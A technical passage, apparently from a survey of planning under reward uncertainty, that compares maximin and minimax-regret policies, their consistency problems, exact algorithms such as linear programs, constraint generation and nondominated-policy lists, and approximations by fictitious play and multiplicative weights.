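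Anderson and Zachary describe a similar problem in energy planning. A planner deciding how much generating capacity Britain needs might consider a scenario in which homes switch to hydrogen heating. Building the hydrogen network would cost a lot whatever capacity the planner chose, but that cost could make the scenario the worst case and so determine the choice. The cost does not affect regret, which is one reason planners often prefer minimax regret. The operator of Britain's electricity grid uses this criterion, under the name "least worst regret", to help choose which parts of the network to reinforce.

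Maximin cannot distinguish between policies if the candidate set contains a reward function that gives every policy the lowest possible value, because all policies then have the same worst case. Buening and colleagues note that an opponent who can choose any prior may choose one under which all rewards are zero.

Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, whose costs they drew independently between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the maximin rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Choosing the option with the lowest mean cost would give 0.325, only 0.004 less than minimax regret. Real problems may not resemble these random ones, and the worst scenario may be much less likely than the others.

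### Options that nobody chooses

Chernoff objected to minimax regret because adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the other options it selects. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a case in which a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three actions but, when one becomes unavailable, strongly prefers one of the remaining two. Maximin avoids this problem. Each option's worst value depends on that option alone, so adding or removing options never changes the order of the rest.

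Anderson and Zachary show that someone can manipulate a minimax-regret choice by adding an option. If an existing option is the unique best in some scenario, a suitable decoy can always make it the minimax-regret choice. The decoy is extremely good in that scenario and bad in all the others. It gives every existing option a large regret in that scenario, but the favoured option's regret is the smallest. A firm bidding for a public project could therefore help its own bid by getting such a decoy onto the list. Anderson and Zachary also prove that, under mild conditions, any other regret-based rule avoids this problem only if it amounts to minimising expected cost for some prior.

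Pairwise choices can even go round in a circle. Suppose the agent must pick one policy outright, and three policies have these values:

| Policy | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If only F and G are available, F's largest regret is 3 and G's is 2, so the agent picks G. By the same calculation, it picks H over G and F over H.

Manski cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that consistency axioms alone are not a sound basis for judging a decision rule, because the context of the choice matters. This argument has some merit, since the available options carry information about what was achievable. For an agent in a fixed environment, the set of policies is also harder to manipulate than a list of bids. A new action affects the regret of existing policies only if it raises the best achievable value under some candidate reward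 function. But designers still decide which actions to give the agent.

### Changing the plan midway

The available options also change as an agent carries out its plan. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, consider a student with an exam in two days, who can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The exam may be hard or easy. With illustrative numbers, the student's total rewards might be:

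| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret today | Largest regret tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study, study | 7 | 0 | 6 | – |
| Play, study | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Play, play | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Today, the best plan is to play and then study. By tomorrow, the student can no longer study on both days, so the best achievable result with a hard exam falls from 7 to 3. Playing again then has the smaller regret, so the student never studies, despite having learned nothing new about the exam.

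Halpern and Leung show that the student would stick to the plan if she kept including the lost option when calculating regret. Studying tomorrow then has a maximum regret of 4 and playing has 6, measured against the original best results of 7 and 6. To do the same, an agent must fix B(R) at the start and count the rewards it has already earned under each candidate reward function.

A maximin agent needs such a record too. If it faces the left-or-right choice twice, it can guarantee a total of 1 by going once each way. But if it ignores the first step when planning the second, it tosses a coin, and its guarantee falls to 1/2.

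When the agent receives evidence, it must still keep lost options in the comparison to avoid such reversals, but this is no longer enough. Halpern and Leung cite Epstein and Le Breton's result that, under minimal assumptions, only agents that maximise expected utility are sure to avoid them.

Lim and Park explain why re-solving a worst-case problem can make evidence useless. Suppose an agent allows every prior and updates each by Bayes' rule. Unless the evidence rules out some candidate reward function, the updated priors are again the full set, so the agent faces the same problem as before.

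The agent could instead choose a rule for responding to evidence in advance and follow it whatever happens. Lim and Park discuss an example from the economist Jörg Stoye, in which a fair coin assigns each of 1,100 patients to an old or a new treatment. By chance, 1,000 patients get the old treatment and 550 of them recover, while 99 of the 100 on the new treatment recover. If the treatments have N₀ and N₁ patients and recovery rates y₀ and y₁, the minimax-regret rule chooses the new treatment when

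N₁(y₁ − 1/2) − N₀(y₀ − 1/2) > 0

The left side is 49 − 50 = −1, so the rule chooses the old treatment. Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior for this problem puts all its probability on the two true recovery rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of less than 2, so a planner who follows the rule acts on beliefs that the trial data strongly contradict.

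A fair coin would practically never divide the patients so unevenly, so the rule can handle this case badly without much consequence. But Lim and Park's simulations of trials with 1,000 patients show that less extreme conflicts are not negligible. The rule sometimes keeps the old treatment when a standard statistical test favours the new one, particularly when the recovery rates are close to 0 or 1.

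In their other example, which involves no such freak event in the study design, two studies estimate the effect of a policy, each with a standard error of 1. The true effect in the target population may differ from the first study's by up to 2 and from the second's by up to 1. These numbers meet the conditions under which the minimax-regret rule uses only the second study. If the estimates are 5 and −0.05, the rule rejects the policy, although even a cautious reading of the first study puts the effect above 1.

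Lim and Park propose applying the worst-case criterion after the evidence arrives, and only to the possibilities that are still plausible. In the reward setting, the agent would drop candidate reward functions that fit the evidence badly and protect itself against the rest. It would then have no reason to abandon its plan, but it would lose the original worst-case rule's guarantee for every candidate.

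### When no policy does well under every candidate

If the candidates conflict enough, even the best guarantee is poor. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with proportional regret, the share of the attainable value that a policy loses. If L(R) is the value of the worst policy for R, the proportional regret of π is

[ B(R) − V(π, R) ] / [ B(R) − L(R) ]

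This is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Shifting or rescaling R does not change it.

Turner proves that if the candidate set contains both R and a reversed version of it, −mR + b with m > 0, then every policy has a proportional regret of at least 1/2 under one of them, unless all policies are equally good. Reversing a reward function swaps its best and worst policies, so a policy with proportional regret x under R has proportional regret 1 − x under the reversed version, and either x or 1 − x is at least 1/2.

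In Turner's example, an agent can move freely between two states. One candidate reward function rewards it for being in the first state and the other for the second. Over the long run, the agent can do no better than alternate, which loses half the attainable reward under each candidate. With ten states and a candidate for each, it would do best to divide its time equally among them, losing nine-tenths of the attainable reward under each candidate.

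The condition is easy to meet. If the designer knows only that the reward in each state lies between a and b, the set contains a reversed version of every reward function in it. Two candidates can be enough, as in the act-or-wait example, where R2 is R1 multiplied by −1/10. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) uses an earlier result of this kind, by Everitt and colleagues, to argue that watching people does not help unless one assumes something about how they choose, because without such an assumption any behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

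Averaging over the candidate reward functions does not help either, because R and an equally likely mirror image cancel out. The agent needs a narrower candidate set or a chance to learn more about the reward.

Turner also considers a supervisor who learns the true reward function and corrects the agent after t steps. If the agent can always return to its starting state within k steps of the correction, its proportional regret is at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ. With γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, this bound is about 14 per cent. It assumes that the supervisor can switch the agent to any policy, which Turner admits is unrealistic. Even with such a supervisor, correction does not help an agent that has to make an irreversible choice beforehand.

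## Exact algorithms for small decision problems

If there are only a few candidate reward functions, linear programming finds the maximin and minimax-regret policies exactly. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function of unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves programs with many thousands of unknowns. Minimax regret becomes much harder to compute when the candidates fill a region, for example when a designer can give only a range for each reward.

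### Linear programs for a list of candidates

A policy's value under one reward function is linear in its occupancy measure μ, but the smallest of several such values is not. To get around this, we add an unknown v for the guaranteed value and require every candidate to give at least that much:

maximise v over μ and v, subject to

Σ μ(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) ≥ v, for every candidate Rᵢ

together with the flow equations and the condition that no entry of μ be negative. With 100 states, five actions and 20 candidates, the program has 501 unknowns, 100 flow equations and 20 inequalities for the candidates. The solution gives the action probabilities in each state. Remembering the past would not improve the guarantee, as Grand-Clément shows, because every policy with a memory has the same occupancy measure as some policy that looks only at the current state.

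Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. To derive it here, we attach a multiplier qᵢ ≥ 0 to each candidate's inequality and a multiplier W(s) to each state's flow equation, then add everything to the objective:

v + Σ qᵢ [ Σ μ(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) − v ] + Σ W(s) [ p₀(s) + discounted inflow to s − Σ μ(s, a) ]

For any μ and v that meet the constraints, this sum is at least v, so its maximum is an upper bound on the guarantee. The bound is finite only if the terms in v cancel, which requires the qᵢ to add up to 1, and if no entry of μ has a positive coefficient. What remains is Σ p₀(s) W(s), and the dual looks for the lowest such bound:

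minimise Σ p₀(s) W(s) over q and W, subject to

W(s) ≥ Σ qᵢ Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′), for every s and a

The multipliers qᵢ are therefore a prior over the candidates. For a fixed q, the smallest W satisfying the inequalities is the best achievable value from each state under the averaged reward function. The dual minimises this value over q, so it finds the least favourable prior. Solvers normally return both the policy and this prior.

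In the left-or-right example, the program requires μ(left) ≥ v and μ(right) ≥ v. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the solution is a coin toss, with v = 1/2. A planner that only had the even prior might go left every time, but the linear program returns the coin toss.

For minimax regret, we first solve an ordinary planning problem for each candidate to find its best achievable value B(Rᵢ). These are then known numbers, and one more linear program finishes the job:

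minimise δ over μ and δ, subject to

B(Rᵢ) − Σ μ(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) ≤ δ, for every candidate Rᵢ

again with the flow equations. In the act-or-wait example, the inequalities are 10 − 10x ≤ δ and x ≤ δ. The solution is x = 10/11, and the multipliers are 1/11 for R1 and 10/11 for R2, the least favourable prior found earlier.

Both programs rely on randomisation. Suppose an agent passes through a row of states and goes left or right in each. In state i, going left earns aᵢ under R1, going right earns aᵢ under R2, and nothing else earns anything. Without discounting, tossing a fair coin in every state guarantees half the sum of the aᵢ in expectation under either reward function. An agent that can't randomise can match this only if the numbers aᵢ split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether they do is a standard NP-hard problem, so a method that always solved it quickly would also give fast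 methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. The problem is therefore hard for deterministic policies even with only two candidate reward functions.

### When the candidates fill a region

Suppose the designer knows only a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each state and action. Since μ has no negative entries, the worst reward function for every policy sets each reward to its lower bound, so the agent can find the maximin policy by planning with the lower bounds. If the designer gives other linear constraints, such as "this reward is at least twice that one", finding the worst reward function for a given policy is a linear program. Replacing that program with its dual turns the maximin problem into a single linear program.

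Minimax regret is different because the best achievable value B(R) changes with R. Suppose waiting is worth 0 and acting is worth r, which can be anything from −1 to 10. An agent that acts half the time has a regret of 1/2 at r = −1, 0 at r = 0 and 5 at r = 10. A search for the worst case that starts below zero and moves r in whichever direction increases the regret would stop at −1 and report 1/2 instead of 5.

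Regret is convex in R, so it always reaches its maximum at a corner of the region. We could list all the corners and use the program above, but 50 rewards with separate bounds give 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵. Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard in general, so probably no method is fast on every problem.

### Letting the reward change at every step

One tempting shortcut is to work backwards from the end, as in ordinary planning, and let an imaginary adversary choose the worst reward function separately at each step. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, show how to split up regret for this purpose. In the notation used here, with discounting,

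B(R) − V(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) × [ value lost under R by taking a in s instead of the best action ]

The identity is correct for any single R, but a stepwise calculation lets the adversary switch candidates between steps, which changes the problem. Suppose the agent makes the left-or-right choice twice. If it goes once each way, it loses 1 point whichever candidate is true. If it goes left twice, it may lose 2. An adversary who picks the reward function after seeing each move can make every policy lose 2, so the stepwise calculation gives both policies the same worst-case loss. In 2009, Regan and Boutilier rejected stepwise planning for regret because it gives the adversary too much power.

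As a compromise, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary switch only every n steps. The regret computed this way is still an upper bound on the policy's true maximum regret, and multiplying n by a whole number never makes the best achievable bound worse. In their tests, which varied both costs and transitions, a larger n gave better policies but required more computation time.

They also claim that the stepwise method (n = 1) is exact when the uncertain quantities vary independently between state-action pairs. This claim is false even for a single decision. Suppose each of two actions is worth either 0 or 1, independently of the other. Choosing by coin toss gives a maximum regret of 1/2, but an adversary who sets the values after seeing the chosen action can always make the regret 1.

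### Constraint generation

Regan and Boutilier's 2009 method keeps one reward function for the whole run and avoids listing all the corners. It alternates between two problems.

The master problem is the linear program for minimax regret, restricted to a short list of reward functions. Its solution gives a policy μ and a value δ. Because the list is incomplete, δ is a lower bound on the true minimax regret. The subproblem then searches the whole region for the reward function under which μ has the most regret. If that regret equals δ, μ attains the lower bound and is therefore a minimax-regret policy. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the new reward function to the list and solves the master problem again.

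Suppose r lies between −1 and 10, and the list starts with only r = 10. The master problem gives x = 1 and δ = 0. The subproblem then gives a regret of 1 for always acting, at r = −1, so the method adds that reward function to the list. The master problem now gives x = 10/11 and δ = 10/11. The subproblem gives no larger regret, so the method stops with two values of r on the list.

In every round, the minimax regret lies between the master problem's δ and the regret from the subproblem. A user who doesn't need the exact answer can stop once these two bounds are close. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the gap shrank quickly at first, and the method usually needed few reward functions.

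The subproblem takes most of the time. The adversary chooses both a reward function and the best policy for it, and the value of that policy is a product of the two choices, which a linear program cannot express. Regan and Boutilier therefore introduce a variable I(s, a) that is 1 if the adversary takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. In essence, the subproblem is

maximise Σ p₀(s) V(s) − Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a), subject to

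V(s) ≤ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + M [1 − I(s, a)], for every s and a

with R in the region and exactly one action per state having I = 1. The number M is so large that the inequality matters only for the chosen action. This is a mixed-integer program, because some of its unknowns must be whole numbers. Solvers handle such programs by searching through combinations, and ten states with five actions already allow 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, deterministic policies.

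To save time, Regan and Boutilier also tried letting I take fractional values, which turns the subproblem into a linear program. The computed values V are then too high because they include part of M. But the resulting reward function still belongs to the region, so solving an ordinary planning problem with it gives the policy's true regret for that reward function. On random problems, the error in minimax regret averaged well under 10 per cent. However, the approximation may miss the worst reward function, in which case δ understates how much the policy could lose.

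### Listing the policies that could be optimal

The adversary's policy is always the best one for some reward function in the region. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call such policies nondominated. This is stricter than the earlier definition, under which a policy can be undominated even if it is second best for every reward function.

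If we have a list of all the nondominated policies, we don't need the mixed-integer subproblem. For each policy on the list, a small linear program finds the reward function under which that policy beats the current one by the most. The largest of these margins is the current policy's maximum regret. On random problems with three to seven states, this was about ten times as fast as the mixed-integer method. Xu and Mannor had put the whole list into one large linear program, which took more than 100 seconds when the list had over 1,000 policies.

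To build the list, Regan and Boutilier's πWitness algorithm starts with the best policy for an arbitrary reward function. It then tries small changes to each policy it finds, such as taking a different action in one starting state and continuing as before. For each change, it uses a linear program to search for a reward function under which the changed policy beats everything on the list. If one exists, the algorithm finds the best policy for that reward function and adds it. When no change helps, the list is complete, because some change of this kind improves any policy that is not optimal for a given reward function.

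The length of the list depends much more on the number of unknown reward parameters than on the number of states. When the reward depended on only two features of the state, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of policies from about 3 to 11. With 64 states and more unknown parameters, the list grew quickly:

| Unknown reward parameters | Average number of policies | Average time to find them |
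|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list of policies may be good enough. Suppose that, under every reward function in the region, the best policy on the list is within ε of the best policy overall. Using the list then understates any policy's largest regret by at most ε, and so understates the minimax regret by at most ε. Regan and Boutilier prove that the chosen policy's true largest regret is within 2ε of the minimum. This bound can be tightened to ε, because the policy's true largest regret is at most ε above the computed minimax regret, which is never above the true minimum. In tests with 256 states and six parameters, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2 per cent. Finding them took just under two hours on average, but each regret calculation then took less than 0.4 seconds.

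πWitness does not report ε, so its user cannot tell when the list is good enough. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, solved this problem a year later. Each policy on the list is the best one available in some part of the region, and within that part the shortfall is convex, so it is largest at a corner. Their algorithm computes the shortfall at all these corners, adds the best policy for the worst corner, and repeats. It therefore knows ε at every step. On random problems with 128 states, 500 policies reduced ε to less than 1 per cent of its initial value.

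Oh and Kim's *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* gives a faster way to build the list. The reward functions for which a given policy is optimal form a flat-sided cell, and these cells fill the region. The algorithm computes the walls of a cell directly from the conditions for optimality, then steps across each wall to find the optimal policy on the other side. πWitness compares each new policy with all the others it has found, but here the work per policy does not depend on the length of the list, so the total time is proportional to the number of policies on the list.

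Oh and Kim's approximate version follows random straight lines through the region and collects the policies whose cells the lines cross. On problems with 64 states and about 10,700 nondominated policies, it brought the error below 5 per cent in 26 seconds, while πWitness took 243 seconds. It needed about ten times as many policies to do so (730 against 72) because it does not try to find the most useful ones first. Only the straight-line method got the error below 1 per cent within the 20-minute limit.

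### Choosing questions by regret

Regan and Boutilier developed these algorithms to choose which reward to ask a user about. They set the number b in each question halfway between the current bounds, so each answer halves one interval. They ask about the state-action pair with the largest product of interval width and how often the minimax-regret policy, or the adversary's policy, visits the pair. A reward that neither policy collects cannot affect the current regret, however uncertain it is. This rule needs no prior, unlike calculating the value of information.

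In tests on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, using simulated users with a fixed reward function, the rule reduced the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. At that point, one policy was optimal for every reward function still possible, even though 67.8 per cent of the total length of the reward intervals remained. The rule selected no questions about most state-action pairs, but up to eight about a few important ones.

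Always halving the widest interval reduced the total length to 15.6 per cent of its original value, but lowered regret more slowly than the regret rule did. The questions that reveal the most about the rewards are therefore not always the most useful for choosing a policy. The regret rule found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest to prove that the policy was good.

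A more realistic task was to divide three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. This gave 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action pairs. Each question would take a lot of computation in practice, because a server has to run simulations to work out how useful an allocation is. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12 per cent of the pairs. Choosing questions by the maximin policy's visits instead covered 68 per cent of the pairs and reduced regret more slowly.

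Regret-driven questions even led to a higher guaranteed value than maximin-driven ones in the random problems, except at the very beginning. The proposed explanation is that the regret-driven questions were more informative. The maximin policy also has a weakness here because it depends only on the lower bounds on rewards. If the user says that a reward is below b, the policy stays the same, even if the answer has ruled out every policy that might have been better.

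Regan and Boutilier later tested a system that prompts people with dementia through a 14-step task such as washing their hands. The reward function had 12 unknown parameters, and a caregiver would have to say how to weigh finishing the task against delays and intrusive prompts. Each regret calculation took under a second when it used fewer than 5 per cent of the nondominated policies. With a fixed set of policies, the guaranteed regret stopped improving after about 40 questions, at 18 per cent of its initial level. Regan and Boutilier then updated the set during the ten seconds or so that a user takes to answer, dropping policies that the answers had ruled out and adding new ones. With these updates, the method found the optimal policy after about 60 questions.

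In all these experiments, the simulated users answered correctly. A real user's mistake could permanently exclude the true reward function, and the reported regret would still keep falling. People may also confuse the reward for being in a state with the value of what it leads to, a problem that Regan and Boutilier mention but do not address.

### Uncertain transitions and small sets of policies

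Later work on exact methods has mostly let the transition probabilities vary too. A policy then has a different occupancy measure under each candidate, so the linear programs above no longer apply. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues) samples a finite set of possible processes and computes the policy's value separately in each. These calculations multiply the unknown probability of an action by the unknown value of taking it. The paper handles these products with a mixed-integer program, exactly for deterministic policies and approximately for randomised ones.

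In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (August 2026) fix the reward function and let only the transitions vary. They prove that finding the randomised policy that minimises the maximum regret is NP-hard, even if the transitions vary independently between state-action pairs. Checking whether a given policy's regret stays below some limit is also hard. These results are further evidence against the claim that stepwise planning solves the independent case exactly.

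One of their examples shows how uncertain transitions differ from uncertain rewards. If an uncertain transition has probability x, one policy beats another by x(1 − x)/(4 − x). The two policies are equally good at both corners, where x is 0 or 1, but the gap between them is largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54, so checking only the corners would miss it. With uncertain rewards and known transitions, the difference in value between two policies is linear in the reward function, so checking the corners is always enough.

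Lutz and colleagues consider a finite list of possible processes that can differ in both transitions and rewards. They assume that the agent learns the true process shortly before it has to act, but that there is time to prepare and approve only k policies in advance. A rescue team, for example, can't rehearse a separate plan for every possible map of a disaster area. They aim to choose k deterministic policies so that, whichever process is true, at least one of the policies has low regret.

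They prove that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1. Their proof turns a logical formula into a list of processes, one for each clause, in which each action sets a variable to true or false. A policy has zero regret in all of them exactly when the assignment it chooses satisfies the formula. These processes differ in their transitions, so the proof does not cover the case in which only rewards are uncertain, but the left-or-right row above does.

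The KAPS algorithm searches over ways to divide the processes into k groups and over policies within each group. To decide whether to rule out a partly specified policy, it completes that policy optimally for each process separately. No shared completion can do better than these separate ones, so if they have too much regret, KAPS drops the whole branch.

For k = 1, Lutz and colleagues gave each method five minutes on 13 problems. KAPS proved its policy optimal on nine of them, and the mixed-integer program from Ahmed and colleagues did so on three. KAPS finished the largest maintenance problem, with 501 states and 18 candidates, in nine seconds. Only the costs of labour and materials are uncertain in that problem, so the linear program for minimax regret would solve it with about 2,000 unknowns if randomised policies were acceptable.

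Preparing a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one. It eliminated regret in two of the benchmarks, a power-management task and a small grid world. Engelen and colleagues found the same pattern with an approximate method in a simulated data centre, where the largest regret in their samples fell from 14.3 with one policy to 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten.

The agent or its user still has to pick the right policy from the set. Engelen and colleagues let the agent try each policy repeatedly and compare the returns. After 10,000 trials, the agent had identified the best of ten policies in only about half the runs, although its choice was usually almost as good. An agent that never sees its rewards can't choose this way, so a user would have to tell it which policy to follow or answer enough questions for it to work out which one is right.

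## Approximating worst-case policies by repeated play

The exact methods need a full model of the environment and a list of its states. An agent that learns from camera images or in a physics simulator usually has neither, but its designer can still train it on any single reward function. This is enough to approximate the worst-case policies. The designer trains the agent for some prior over the candidate reward functions, adjusts the prior in response to what the agent learned, and repeats.

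### Training against the current worst case

The simplest version always trains the agent on the candidate reward function under which its current policy does worst. Eysenbach and colleagues use the 21-armed bandit to show why this fails. Suppose the agent starts with arm 0. The worst goal for that arm is 20, so the designer trains on goal 20 and the agent learns to pick arm 20. The worst goal is now 0, so the agent goes back to arm 0. It alternates between these two arms forever and never reaches arm 10, the maximin choice.

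Choosing at random between the policies in the cycle does not help here. A coin toss between arms 0 and 20 has an expected reward of −200 under either goal, while arm 10 gets −100.

Other pairs of learners can get stuck in the same way. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* considers a classifier that trains against a program trying to fool it. If the classifier learns only from the program's current strategy, the two can cycle through strategies while the classifier loses every time.

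### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949, each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves, instead of just the last one. In the reward setting, the agent first finds the best policy for the average of the earlier priors. This is an ordinary planning problem, because the average prior gives a mean reward function. The designer then finds the candidate reward function under which a random choice among the agent's policies so far does worst, and adds it to the average prior.

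The table shows ten rounds on the bandit, starting with arm 0. When goals 0 and 20 are equally bad, the designer picks goal 0.

| Round | Agent's arm | Worst goal for the arms so far | Share of goal 20 in the average prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 3/5 |
| 6 | 12 | 20 | 2/3 |
| 7 | 13 | 0 | 4/7 |
| 8 | 11 | 0 | 1/2 |
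| 9 | 10 | 0 | 4/9 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 2/5 |

The arms now circle around 10 instead of jumping between the ends. A random choice among the ten arms has an expected reward of −126.4 under its worst goal. Against the average prior, the agent's best choice is arm 8, with an expected reward of −96. The best possible guarantee lies between these two numbers, because the random choice already guarantees −126.4 and the agent's best expected reward under any prior is at least the best guarantee. The difference, 30.4, is the duality gap, and the designer can stop when it is small enough.

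Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the gap always shrinks to zero in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) reports that fictitious play can fail to converge in other games, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 with a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors.

Even in zero-sum games, fictitious play can converge slowly. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) works through ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where both players choose the first option once, the second three times, the third five times, the first seven times, and so on. The runs get longer because a longer history takes more rounds to outweigh. After 900 rounds, the players have chosen the three options 280, 300 and 320 times, and the gap is 0.044. Reducing the gap to 0.0044 takes 90,000 rounds.

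The gap here shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play always converges at least this fast. Robinson's proof gives only a rate of t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for players with m and n options. For 21 arms and 11 goals the exponent is −1/30, so halving the bound would take about a billion (2³⁰) times as many rounds.

Karlin's conjecture is false. In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), Daskalakis and Pan found games with n options in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n) if ties are broken in the way that slows it most. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) shows that the same games reach Karlin's rate under a fixed tie-breaking rule. Wang then constructed a game with ten options in which the rate is still only t^(−1/3), even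 though no ties occur after the first round.

*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, November 2026) proved that the rate can be slower still. For every whole number k ≥ 2, the paper constructs a game with (k + 1)² − 5 options in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). With k = 8, the game has 76 options, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. The construction has a computer-checked proof. These games are designed to be hard, and experiments had long suggested that Karlin's rate holds in more typical games. Moving in discrete steps also contributes to the slowness. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a result by Harris that a continuous-time version converges at a rate of 1/t.

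The general bound is useless for neural networks. When Eysenbach and colleagues apply it to a network with a million parameters, counting every possible setting of the parameters as a separate option, it allows for an astronomical number of rounds.

### Multiplicative weights

With another method, the number of rounds needed does not depend on how many policies there are. Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, describe it as a "soft version of fictitious play". The designer shifts the prior a little towards every candidate under which the agent did badly, instead of putting all the new weight on the worst one.

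Suppose there are n candidates and every policy's value lies between 0 and 1. Each candidate starts with a weight of 1. In round t, the designer rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, which gives a prior qₜ, and the agent finds the best policy πₜ for it. The designer then updates each weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ (1 − ε)^V(πₜ, Rᵢ)

Here ε is a small step size. A candidate keeps its weight if the policy earned nothing under it, and otherwise loses some. After T rounds, the agent's final policy π̄ is a random choice among π₁, …, π_T.

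The proof that this works is short. In each round, the total weight falls to at most exp(−ε V(πₜ, qₜ)) times what it was. Candidate i's own weight after T rounds is 1 − ε raised to the power of the total value that the policies earned under Rᵢ. Since one candidate's weight cannot exceed the total, taking logarithms and dividing by εT gives

average of V(πₜ, qₜ) ≤ V(π̄, Rᵢ) + ε + ln(n)/(εT), for every candidate Rᵢ

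Each πₜ is the best policy for its prior, so every term in the average on the left is at least the maximin value v. The value of π̄ under any candidate is therefore at least v minus the two error terms. Setting ε = √(ln(n)/T) makes these terms equal, and their sum is at most δ after

T = 4 ln(n)/δ² rounds

For an error of 0.1, this is about 1,200 rounds with 20 candidates and about 5,500 with a million. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. To minimise the largest regret instead, the designer raises the weights of the candidates under which a policy's regret is high. This also requires estimating the best achievable value under every candidate.

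The number of rounds needed depends more on the scale of the rewards than on the number of candidates. If values range from −ρ to ρ, Arora and colleagues give a bound of 16ρ² ln(n)/δ² rounds for n candidates and an error of δ. In the act-or-wait example with a possible loss of 1,000, getting within 1 point of the best guarantee could take 11 million rounds by this bound, though a linear program solves the problem at once. A single candidate with very large rewards or losses can therefore make the method slow, even if all the others have small ones.

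### Learning from an expert without copying their mistakes

Freund and Schapire had used this method to solve games approximately in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, applied it to an agent that watches an expert but does not know the reward function. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of k known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars, with each feature's sign chosen so that more of it is better. The agent maximises its improvement over the expert under the worst weights:

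maximise over π: min over w of [ w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert) ]

where μ(π) now lists the discounted totals of the k features under policy π. This is the maximin problem with the expert's value as the reference point and each feature as a candidate reward function.

In each round, their algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, computes its feature totals, and lowers the weights of the features on which the policy compares well with the expert. The bound on the number of rounds grows with ln k, where k is the number of features. The bound for an earlier method by Abbeel and Ng grows with k ln k, so with 100 features the new bound is 100 times smaller, apart from constant factors.

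The earlier method tried to match the expert's feature totals, so it performed about the same as the expert. Syed and Schapire's agent can do better when some policy scores higher than the expert on every feature, because that policy is better whatever the true weights are. When no such policy exists, the agent is still guaranteed to do almost as well as the expert, because it can always copy the expert. Both results depend on the designer getting the sign of each weight right. If a feature that the designer thought good is in fact harmful, the agent may increase it and do worse than the expert.

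If there is no expert, the designer can set the expert's feature totals to zero. The algorithm then approximates the ordinary maximin policy over the features. The agent need not solve each planning problem exactly, because small errors in the policies and their feature totals add only small amounts to the final error.

### Why the agent should use the averaged policy

The multiplicative-weights guarantee applies to a random choice among all the policies, not to the last one. In the example where going left earns 1 point under one candidate and going right earns 1 point under the other, suppose the agent starts with an even prior and goes left whenever the weights are equal. The first candidate then loses weight, so the agent goes right, which makes the weights equal again, and the agent alternates forever. The average of its policies is the coin toss that guarantees half a point, but neither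 policy alone guarantees any points.

Syed and Schapire point out that at least one policy in the mixture must do as well as the mixture itself under the true reward function. This is true because an average cannot exceed its largest term, but it does not help the agent choose a policy. Whether going left or going right is better depends on the true reward function, which the agent does not know.

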